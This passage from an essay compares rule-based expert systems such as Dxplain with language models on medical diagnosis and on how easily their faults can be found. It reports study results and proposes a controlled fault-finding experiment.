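The brittleness of expert systems is an argument for neural networks only if neural networks are less brittle. In one respect they probably are, because a current language model is trained on far more information than MYCIN's experts entered, so it is less likely to lack a fact about cholera. But like MYCIN, it can give a confident answer to a question it was not prepared for.

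Medical diagnosis gives a rare direct comparison between old and new. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, gave 36 patient cases to Dxplain, one of the four commercial programs that Berner's team had tested in 1994, and to ChatGPT and Gemini. Becker's Hospital Review's *Traditional AI better at diagnosis* reports how often each one listed the correct diagnosis:

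| Program | With laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Dxplain | 72% | 56% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 42% |
| Gemini | 58% | 39% |

Cheng's proof requires the old program to be "strictly weaker", and on this task it was not. The result needs caution because the gap between 72% and 64% is only three of the 36 cases, the researchers work at Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that has run Dxplain since 1984, and language models have improved a great deal since the test. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI* also describes preliminary work suggesting that a language model could pull the findings out of a doctor's notes and pass them to a program like Dxplain. The language model would then do the translation into a fixed vocabulary that people used to do by hand.

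In 2025, researchers from the same hospital group ran a larger test, published in April 2026. They gave 21 general-purpose language models 29 standardised cases, revealing each case in stages, and medical students scored the answers against a standard reference manual. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the models often handled the diagnostic process badly, especially the differential diagnosis, which is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The four commercial programs of 1994 were also weak at this, but the two studies used different cases and scoring, so they don't show which generation does better.

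Both recent studies used ordinary cases from medical teaching and practice, so neither tested unfamiliar inputs. They show that learned models make mistakes on familiar cases, which is some reason to expect mistakes on unfamiliar ones. The pneumonia project provides better evidence about what happens when circumstances change. Its neural networks had probably learned the asthma pattern, which held in the records but would not have held for patients whom a hospital sent home.

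People may be able to foresee the failures of hand-written systems more easily than those of learned ones. Anyone who read a hand-written program that found trees in photographs by looking for green could tell that it would fail in autumn. A learned tree detector would probably do much better overall, but its weak spots would depend on which species were rare in its training photographs, and nobody could identify them by reading the weights. This advantage of readable rules does not extend to omissions like the one in the cholera case.

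### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether readable systems are safer, researchers would have to compare them with less readable systems that do the same task with the same breadth. A program that does less is usually easier to check for that reason alone, so showing that a ten-rule list is clearer than a chatbot proves very little. The people looking for faults would also need the same budget for both systems, and tools suited to each. For rules, those tools would include automatic checkers like the one Suwa's team built. For a neural network, they would include mass testing and methods for studying its internal parts.

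Antibiotic advice would be a suitable task. Researchers could build a rule-based adviser and a neural one that did equally well on ordinary patients, and a separate team could put twenty known faults into each. Some faults would be wrong statements, such as a mistaken age limit, and others would be omissions, such as missing advice about fluids. Two equally skilled groups would each get 200 hours to find the faults in one system and predict what it would do with patients outside its domain. Blinded specialists could judge how dangerous the remaining errors were. The comparison should also include false alarms and the cost of building each system.

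No one appears to have published such a comparison. The apartment experiments came closest in one way, because some people saw the same model with its weights hidden, but those models were tiny. Caruana's group compared readable and unreadable models on the same patients, but did not record how long the checking took or how many faults the readers missed. Feldman and colleagues used a realistic medical task, but measured how often the programs were right, not how well people could find the programs' errors. Rudin's comparison of a three-rule model with COMPAS has the same limitation.

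Even a very good study could not currently settle the question for general-purpose AI. No readable system has the breadth of a language model, not even Cyc, the most determined attempt to build one, so researchers can make the comparison only on narrow tasks. If the rule-based adviser did better on antibiotics, hospitals would have a good reason to prefer it for that task, but researchers still wouldn't know whether a readable system could be built for everything else.
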